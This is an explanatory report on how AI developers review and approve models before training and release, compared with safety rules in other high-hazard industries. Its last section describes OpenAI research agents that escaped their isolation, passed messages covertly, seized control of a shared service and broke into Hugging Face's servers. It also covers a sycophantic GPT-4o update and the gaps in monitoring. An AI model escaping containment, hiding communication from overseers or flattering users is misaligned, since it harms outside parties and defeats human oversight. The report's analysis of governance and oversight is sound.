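# Safety sign-offs and documentation at AI developers: why they exist and which can be removed safely

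## What must be signed, reviewed and written down before an AI model is trained or released?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI models have rules about what must happen before a model moves from one stage of development to the next. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, other people review the results, someone with authority approves or refuses the move, and the company publishes part of the record. The rules are recent. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the first version, a voluntary commitment, under September 2023. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since begun to require some of the same documents.

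A *sign-off* is a recorded approval from a named person or body, without which a step cannot go ahead. In a *safety review*, people who did not produce the work examine evidence about risk before a decision is made. A review may end in advice that the decision-maker is free to ignore.

A developer sets out its reviews and sign-offs in a *frontier safety framework*, its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and approvals. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High when it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. It reaches Critical when it could enable an expert to develop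 a highly dangerous new one, or could run the whole engineering cycle with no human involved. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical, even if it never plans to release the model.

Most of the writing goes into a few kinds of document. A *system card* is the public document that reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the cards for GPT-6.2 cover tests of whether the model gets round explicit denials, hides obstacles from users, takes destructive actions or carries out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. A *risk report* periodically assesses a developer's overall risk and gives its reasons for proceeding, so it need not coincide with any release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system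 is safe enough for a stated use. It is more demanding to write than a system card because the developer must commit to a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it, rather than list test results and leave the reader to judge. Somebody must also accept, on the company's behalf, the *residual risk*, which is the danger that remains after the safeguards are in place.

### One model's route through OpenAI

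OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed computing environments. In internal deployment, OpenAI's staff and systems use it, whether or not it is later released to the public. In external deployment, OpenAI makes it available to outside people and organisations. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI tightened these arrangements after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

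At the research stage, reviewers must judge whether the containment holds and how far the model's behaviour gives grounds for trust. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The documentation for this stage is new and still unsettled. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

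Two months later, OpenAI was using the term in its daily operations. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company's researchers must now link every research job in which a model works as an agent to an approved safety case. OpenAI probably uses "safety case" for a range of documents, some of them modest, since it's hard to believe that each one is the comprehensive argument the company described as an aspiration in September. Raj doesn't name an office that approves them.

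OpenAI enforces part of the permission in software. A central service called Control Room gives each job an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, the system denies all requests. A researcher therefore can't keep a job running by overlooking a stop order, but the software doesn't check the quality of the safety case behind the job.

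People senior to the researchers get involved less predictably at this stage. OpenAI wrote in November that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders from several departments, and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves room for lower-level staff to settle ordinary research questions alone. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can also put a model through the full procedure during development, by choosing an intermediate version to assess, if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

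Closed environments are much less useful in internal deployment, because the model is there to do real work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, staff can give a model access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), system-level protections and live monitoring. It monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, looking mainly for models that bypass security restrictions, take data out or send sensitive information where it should not go.

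Whether a model needs formal approval at this stage depends on how capable it is. The Preparedness Framework applies to an agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A less capable model still needs the stage review of November 2026, but the advisory group may never review it.

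External deployment requires the most paperwork. Staff first run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, using the best supporting software available. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The findings go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper investigation, which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

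If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists each way severe harm could occur with the safeguards against it, gives evidence of how well they work, estimates the residual risk and describes the weaknesses of the evidence. The group can then recommend release, propose a narrower release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision on release and accepts the residual risk. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

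Developers also write some documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model in scope and records why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The record must include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is useful because it makes OpenAI state in advance what would change its assessment.

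Outside assessors also review some of this work. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, with public reports to follow. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The assessors can embarrass OpenAI with what they publish, but the article mentions no power to delay a release.

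### Can OpenAI's leadership override its advisers?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group taking part. The advisers do not, in OpenAI's words, "have the ability to 'filibuster'". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has criticised OpenAI on this point. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. In the vocabulary above, the group carries out a safety review, and the chief executive gives the sign-off.

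The arrangement has some merit. A single decision-maker cannot later blame a committee, and requiring the advisers to meet before any decision could delay an urgent one to stop. The framework has a fast track for sudden risks, in which the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response. An override would also leave a record, because OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The public has no such right. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a major deployment, but it could leave out that the advisers had disagreed.

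That leaves the board as the main check. The framework gives it formal power to reverse a decision but doesn't require it to approve a release beforehand, so a launch goes ahead unless directors learn of a problem and act. Reversal may also come too late, because a company can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) once it has published them. If the model stays on the company's own servers, the board could still have it withdrawn.

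OpenAI may change the chain. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the document dates to 2023 and that OpenAI's models were reaching thresholds first outlined in it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. There was no public sign of the new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text still governs. In May, OpenAI (2026) described that text as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

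The delay matters because OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI set out those safeguards in the same post as the announcement, but it has not published the update it expected to come first.

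### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrange it

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its central document is the Risk Report, published every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic's own specialists draft the report, and colleagues review it for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the reviewers' criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Anthropic gives no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

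After approving the report, they share it and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board. The board and the Trust are normally informed of the decision but don't make it. Both must explicitly approve, however, when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This analysis argues that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose. Any company that wants to proceed would find that argument convenient, which is presumably why Anthropic requires the extra approval. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. The conditions include a public acknowledgement and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's, but not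 extra approval from the board.

Risk Reports come out two to four times a year, which is too infrequent for approving each model. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties therefore include approving individual development and deployment decisions to which the risk assessments are relevant. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model. For internal models, the public account can come well after the decision to deploy. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and the next Risk Report must discuss whether decisions on internal deployments that began between reports still appear reasonable.

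Anthropic gives outsiders a more definite role than OpenAI does, at least on paper. The Trust can order an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The review is compulsory when both the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers comment within about 30 days, but they do not sign off, even when the review is compulsory.

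Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold, needs a safety case before external release, and a corporate governance body must find that case adequate. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. On paper, this is closer to a committee sign-off than OpenAI's arrangement is, because release depends on the body's judgement.

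### Function, form and source

Each of these requirements has a function, a form and a source, but people who argue about whether a company could drop one often treat it as a single thing. Anthropic, for example, requires two officers to approve a Risk Report every three to six months. The *function* of this rule is to make senior people consider an account of the whole company's risk, which colleagues have already challenged, before they settle plans. Its *form* is which two people sign, what the template contains and how often the report is due. Its *source* is a public promise, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust.

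A company can change the form of a safety requirement without much changing its function. Until July 2026 Anthropic promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The function is to put the full evidence before insiders who can object, and 200 readers may do that as well as several thousand would, though much depends on who chooses them, which the policy does not specify. A company can just as easily keep the form and lose the function. If executives have already fixed the launch date, an advisory group can meet on schedule, file its recommendation and get every signature without affecting the launch.

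Who can change a requirement depends on where it comes from. OpenAI's requirement that researchers link agent jobs to a safety case appears to be an internal rule that the company has chosen to describe in public. The Capabilities Report rests on a published promise. Other documents have more than one source. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major deployments, and the California act also requires it to produce a report on its frontier models. If OpenAI withdrew the promise, the legal duty would remain, but the required document might be less detailed, since OpenAI describes some of its practices under the framework as going beyond what the law now requires.

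## Why do other high-hazard industries require sign-offs and written records?

Chemical plants, oil platforms, air forces and drug companies required sign-offs and written records decades before any AI developer wrote a safety framework. The purpose of a rule is often easier to see in these industries because investigators have established what went wrong without it and what a review or a record would have had to do to prevent it. At the Flixborough chemical plant, nobody examined an engineering change. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, a written warning never reached the people who needed it. An expert flight crew forgot a step they all knew, and a drug company tried to sell a sedative on thin evidence.

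### Flixborough and the review of changes

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England. It killed 28 people and injured 36 others on the site, and damaged 1,821 houses. A Court of Inquiry traced the explosion to a pipe that Nypro's staff had fitted two months earlier (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975).

The works made a raw material for nylon. In one section, hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed under pressure through a chain of six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before. On 27 March staff noticed the fifth reactor leaking, and by the next morning they had found a crack about six feet long. Managers and engineers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe and restart the plant. According to the Court, nobody at the meeting seems to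 have thought the connection "anything other than a routine plumbing job".

The two reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed a bend. Each end connected to a bellows, a flexible steel joint that lets pipework expand as it heats. The pressure pushed on each end of the pipe with a force of about 38 tonnes. Because the ends were out of line, the two forces tended to turn the assembly and push the bellows sideways, a load that bellows are not built to take. The manufacturer warned in its guide against using two bellows out of line without adequate support for the pipe.

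Nobody at Nypro consulted the guide. The engineers calculated whether the pipe could carry the flow and whether a straight pipe would hold the pressure, but they did no calculations for a bent one. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Scaffolding poles supported the pipe from below, and nothing held it down. Staff then tested the assembly for leaks, at a pressure below the level that would open the safety valves. The British Standard called for a more severe test, which the Court believed would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster.

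According to later calculations reported in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the bellows were very likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below the safety valves' setting of 11 bar. The plant ran for almost two months without obvious problems, but the pressure never rose high enough in that time to test the pipe. Its managers could have mistaken those two months for evidence that the pipe was sound.

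The Court blamed the wish to resume production, which led competent people to overlook the hazard. It did not think anyone had knowingly taken a dangerous course. It also blamed the fact that, after the works engineer left early in the year, nobody on site had both the training to recognise a difficult mechanical problem and the authority to insist on solving it. J. F. Hughes, an outside engineer who was available to advise, told the Court that if asked, he would have kept the plant shut until staff had inspected the other reactors and found the cause of the crack.

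Hughes's inspection would have looked for cracks in the reactors, and the pipe was a separate problem. The Court still believed that the delay might have prevented the disaster, because the engineers would have had several days to think about the pipe instead of building it in a rush. A review can therefore help even when the reviewers are looking for the wrong fault, and judging it only by the problems it finds would miss this benefit.

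The crack had also come from a change that nobody had examined properly. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute small leaks without realising that nitrates in the water would corrode the steel.

The Court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. Engineers now call the wider practice *management of change*. It requires someone to review any change to plant, process or procedure for new hazards before it is made. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes the concept as "not widely appreciated in 1974".

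In the United States it became a legal duty under *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Flixborough was only a distant cause. In 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to write the rule after several later disasters, including the 1984 release of poisonous gas at Bhopal, India.

The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before any change, the procedures must address:

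- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- the authorisation it requires

The employer must also tell affected workers about the change and train them before the process restarts, and update the plant's safety information and operating procedures. If the change is large enough to alter the safety information, a separate review before start-up must confirm that the equipment matches its design. That check addresses another failure at Flixborough, where one engineer had sketched proper supports for the pipe but did not insist on them, and nobody built them.

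Federal law doesn't specify who must authorise a change, so two plants with quite different sign-offs can both comply. In a case like Nypro's, I expect the written technical basis to provide most of the protection, because anyone who tried to write it would have found that the calculations were missing.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that satisfies the original design specification. Without this exemption, staff would have to review every new gasket. Nypro's pipe wouldn't have qualified, but someone would have had to notice that. The people at the meeting thought they were doing routine plumbing. AI developers face the same difficulty when they decide whether a new model differs enough from the last one to need a fresh assessment, and the people best placed to judge this are often the ones who want to get on with the work.

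### Piper Alpha: the permit and the safety case

The written permit system on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, failed. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) puts the financial losses at an estimated £2 billion.

Occidental, the company that ran the platform, required a *permit to work* for each maintenance job. The permit authorised the job and showed control-room staff which equipment was out of use. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an engineering body's summary of the public inquiry, follows two of these permits through the day. One covered repairs to a pump that handled condensate, a mixture of light, highly flammable hydrocarbons. The other covered a relief valve in the pump's outlet. Technicians had removed the valve for testing and loosely fitted a blank plate over the gap.

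The technicians could not finish work on the valve before the end of their shift. Their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job. At the handover, the outgoing shift discussed the pump but not the valve. Nobody had entered the valve work in the control room or maintenance logs. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

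Later in the evening the pump in use failed, and the operators needed the spare to keep production going. They knew about the repair permit, so they had the spare returned to service and started it. They didn't know that a valve was missing from pipework that was hard to see from the pump. Condensate most likely leaked out around the plate and caught fire.

A written record matters most at a shift change, because the people who know about the work are about to leave. Occidental's system had recorded the missing valve, but it didn't alert the people about to start the pump. A line on each permit referring to the other might have been enough. An audit that only counted forms would have missed this problem, because both permits existed.

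For some time, permits had often lacked signatures and gas test results, and operators had often closed them without inspecting the work. CCPS quotes the phrase "the procedure was knowingly and flagrantly disregarded". The safety operator who monitored the system reported no problems, and managers took this to mean that all was well. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), the inquiry also found that Occidental had not adequately trained people to run the system.

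Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, examined much more than the permits. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report had warned Occidental's management that a large gas fire could make the platform hard to evacuate safely. The managers thought such a fire unlikely and pointed to the existing protective systems. They also knew that the steel structure could fail within 10 to 15 minutes in a large fire. Tests in May 1988 had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the part of the platform where the fires later burned worst. These facts made the managers' reassurance hard to defend, but nobody had required them to defend it in writing to an outsider.

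The Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* describes what a safety case required of operators after Cullen's report. They had to identify the hazards on each platform, show how they would control the risks and demonstrate that their safety management was adequate. They also had to provide a temporary refuge from fire and explosion, with detailed plans for evacuation and rescue. On Piper Alpha, 81 men had died from smoke in the crew quarters while they waited for instructions.

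Cullen's report was published in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them immediately (Barrell, 1992). A minister told the British Parliament in 1991 that the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, would have to accept a safety case for every offshore installation (Hansard, 1991). The regulations followed in 1992.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the rise of safety cases in other industries to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics had come to think that companies could follow detailed design rules without assessing the safety of a system as a whole. In Britain, regulations from 1984 required major chemical sites to write similar reports. Those regulations were partly influenced by the expert committee that the government set up after the Flixborough explosion.

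Cullen let operators choose the form of many safeguards and the paperwork for them, provided that they could justify their choices. Although gas from the pipelines had fed the fire, he did not call for an immediate requirement to fit shut-off valves on the seabed. He wanted operators to show in their safety cases that they had adequately protected against the hazard. He also thought it neither necessary nor practicable for the whole industry to use one standard permit system, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Offshore installations*.

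### The Model 299 and the pilot's checklist

Some requirements exist because experts forget things. On 30 October 1935 the US Army was testing Boeing's Model 299, a large four-engined bomber, at Wright Field in Ohio. The aircraft climbed too steeply after take-off, stalled and crashed. Ployer Hill, the Army pilot at the controls, and Leslie Tower, Boeing's chief test pilot, died of their injuries.

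Investigators found nothing wrong with the design. The crew had left on the gust lock, a device that holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them. The pilot must release it before flight. Hill was extremely well qualified, and Tower knew the aircraft as well as anyone. More training would probably not have helped, and a design review would have approved the aircraft.

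The Army bought large numbers of a smaller Douglas bomber but also ordered 13 of the Boeing aircraft for trials. According to the usual account, Army pilots then wrote short checklists for the main stages of a flight. The Army kept flying the Boeing, which became the B-17, and checklists became a normal part of aviation.

A checklist of this kind makes the crew look at the lock when they need to release it, which takes a few seconds. It adds no knowledge and needs no judgement from a superior, and it doesn't protect against hazards that nobody thought to list. One crash can't show how much checklists help in general. Better evidence comes from later studies, many of them in hospitals.

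Because the step is already known, a machine can sometimes do the job instead. For example, a designer can arrange the controls so that the pilot cannot open the throttles while the lock is engaged. OpenAI's Control Room software works similarly, because researchers don't have to remember to obey a stop order. A machine would be a much worse substitute for the engineer who was missing at Flixborough.

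### Thalidomide and the outside reviewer

In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier. A 1938 law required the company to submit evidence that the drug was safe. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could begin selling it.

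Kelsey objected because the company's evidence was poor, including its evidence on how the body absorbed thalidomide. She didn't know then that the drug harmed unborn children. Each time she found the application incomplete, the company had to submit more material and the 60 days began again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug. She asked the company about it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company's representatives complained to her superiors and pressed her repeatedly for a decision.

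In late 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe malformations in newborns, often of the arms and legs. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States in March 1962.

Kelsey's success depended heavily on where she worked. Someone inside Richardson-Merrell could have asked the same questions, but managers preparing the launch could have overruled them. Kelsey's superiors at the FDA had nothing to gain from sales of the drug, and they supported her. She also needed very little foresight, because her job was to refuse permission while important evidence was missing, and she did so without knowing what it would show.

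The arrangement still had two serious gaps. A busier or less stubborn reviewer could have let the application through by doing nothing. The law also did not require the FDA's approval to send out drugs for research, and Richardson-Merrell had sent more than two million tablets to over a thousand American doctors under that label before it had permission to sell any. The agency later counted 17 affected children in the United States.

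Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October 1962. From then on, a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA had expressly approved it. The amendments also gave the agency more control over trials, required researchers to seek patients' consent (with some exceptions), and made companies prove with well-controlled studies that their drugs worked.

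What happens when a reviewer stays silent can matter as much as the reviewer's expertise. OpenAI's board is closer to the FDA's position in 1960 than to its position after 1962, because a release goes ahead if the board says nothing. Thalidomide reached American patients through trial tablets, and a developer leaves a similar gap if it reviews models carefully before public release but only lightly before its own staff use them.

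### From accident to rule

After a disaster of this kind, a government usually appoints investigators, they recommend changes, and a legislature or regulator turns some of the recommendations into rules. The time this takes varies widely. Britain introduced its offshore safety case regulations four years after Piper Alpha. American federal law didn't require management of change until 18 years after Flixborough. Congress passed the drug amendments within a year of the discovery about thalidomide, largely because Senator Estes Kefauver had already introduced a bill. The pilots who wrote checklists after the Model 299 crash didn't have to wait for a law.

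Some parts of a rule may not address the accident that got it passed. Kefauver's bill began as an attack on high drug prices, and this affected what the law contained. The most famous part of the amendments requires proof that a drug works, but thalidomide, whose harms got the law passed, worked well as a sedative. The requirement may still be an excellent one.

More often, a rule is too specific to the accident that prompted it. The Court of Inquiry wrote of Flixborough that "such a combination of errors is very unlikely ever to be repeated". That was probably true of the exact combination, but some of the same errors can be enough to cause another accident. The Process Safety Beacon (2012), a safety bulletin for plant workers, described a later accident involving temporary piping installed without a management of change review. As at Flixborough, the piping was badly supported, and stress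 on it contributed to the failure.

Rules written after an accident can also miss some of its lessons. The post of works engineer was vacant at Flixborough, and the Court advised special care with any decision that the absent person would normally have taken or advised on. The American rule of 1992 lists changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but does not mention the departure of a key engineer. In 2009, 35 years after Flixborough, OSHA issued a memorandum on when employers must review changes in personnel. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the memorandum and guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel specialists have read it.

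A safety case offers some protection against this narrowness, because the operator has to look for hazards instead of working through a list of past ones. But people tend to look hardest for the kind of accident they have heard of.

People also forget why a rule exists while the rule is still in force. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who was a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued that organisations have no memory because only people remember, and people move on. After an accident, a company investigates, changes its procedures and circulates a report. Some years later, when most of the people involved have left, a new manager who wants to save money or time asks why the plant follows some tiresome procedure, and nobody can give a reason. The manager drops it, which is sensible given the evidence available, and the accident happens again.

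Kletz recommended that companies write the reason for a procedure into the procedure itself, describe the accident that led to it, and keep telling new staff about that accident. He also said that nobody should abandon a procedure or remove a piece of equipment before finding out why it is there.

His explanation doesn't cover every relapse. Occidental had pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death partly caused by a permit failure, but according to CCPS it made no substantive improvements to the permit system before the Piper Alpha fire. That failure was too recent to have been forgotten. Managers at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, also relaxed requirements whose purpose they had every means of knowing.

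Knowing the reason for a requirement also doesn't always count in favour of keeping it. When divers were in the water around Piper Alpha, staff switched the diesel fire pumps to manual control, because a pump that started automatically could suck a diver into its intake. The practice was stricter than company policy, and a 1983 fire protection audit recommended ending it, but it was still in force when the platform exploded on 6 July 1988. Nobody could reach the pumps to start them after the explosion, although the water might not have helped much because so many of the sprinklers were blocked.

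## Which AI incidents led to new safety requirements?

AI developers have a much shorter accident record than chemical plants or airlines, and outsiders have rarely investigated it. Most of the evidence about the incidents below comes from the companies involved, which also decided what to change afterwards. A company's statement that an accident led to a new rule is weaker evidence than a finding by a court of inquiry, because the company may have been planning the rule anyway.

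### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that Microsoft had run the test, which used an early GPT-4, without asking for the board's approval. He added that the board later received reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

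When Roose published the story in June 2024, Microsoft denied that the Indian test had involved any OpenAI model. A company spokesman later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. OpenAI responded with a general defence of its safety record. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned about the skipped approval only because an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting.

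The two companies already had the right review, but Microsoft could launch without it. No public requirement clearly traces back to this episode. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework about a year later, in December 2023, but gave other reasons for the work. That October, it had linked its plans to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July and to the coming AI Safety Summit in Britain. In Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said the field needed a science of catastrophic risks. Unlike a framework of tests and thresholds, a technical lock on the launch would prevent a partner from skipping an approval.

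### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a post-mortem in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

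OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The automated tests looked good before launch, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy.

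A few testers were uneasy, but the company launched because trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor way to judge the testers' concern because people often enjoy flattery, so the fault that worried the testers could have raised the users' scores.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat deception, unreliability, false statements and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes.

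OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence matters most, because it makes testers' judgement a formal part of the decision. At Flixborough, one engineer sketched proper supports for the pipe but did not insist on them. OpenAI didn't say who gives the new approval, so outsiders can't tell how hard a worried tester would still have to push.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 has led to more new requirements than any other AI incident so far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to Internal Model 1, a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing this model and others on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and use security flaws. Staff had turned off many of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

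Copies of the model, each working as an agent on its own task, were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. They bypassed both restrictions, left messages for each other in a shared internal service, and searched for solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, played a smaller part.

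Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this publicly on 21 July. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

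OpenAI already had automated monitors that could have caught much of this. They read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its actions, and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest, which was frontier training runs and its staff's use of models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that they did not cover all runs in which models used tools. They weren't running on the ExploitGym evaluations at all.

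OpenAI also protected its customers better than its own test systems. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Similarly, thalidomide had reached American patients through drug testing, which had weaker safeguards than drug sales.

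Better monitoring would not have been enough, however, because OpenAI staff had received warnings and let the work continue. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that the agents were passing messages, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

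A week later the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

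The restart closely resembles the one at Flixborough, because OpenAI's staff repaired the damage and resumed work before they understood its cause. J. F. Hughes, the engineer who would have kept Nypro's plant shut until someone had explained the crack, would presumably have asked why the agents were attacking the service.

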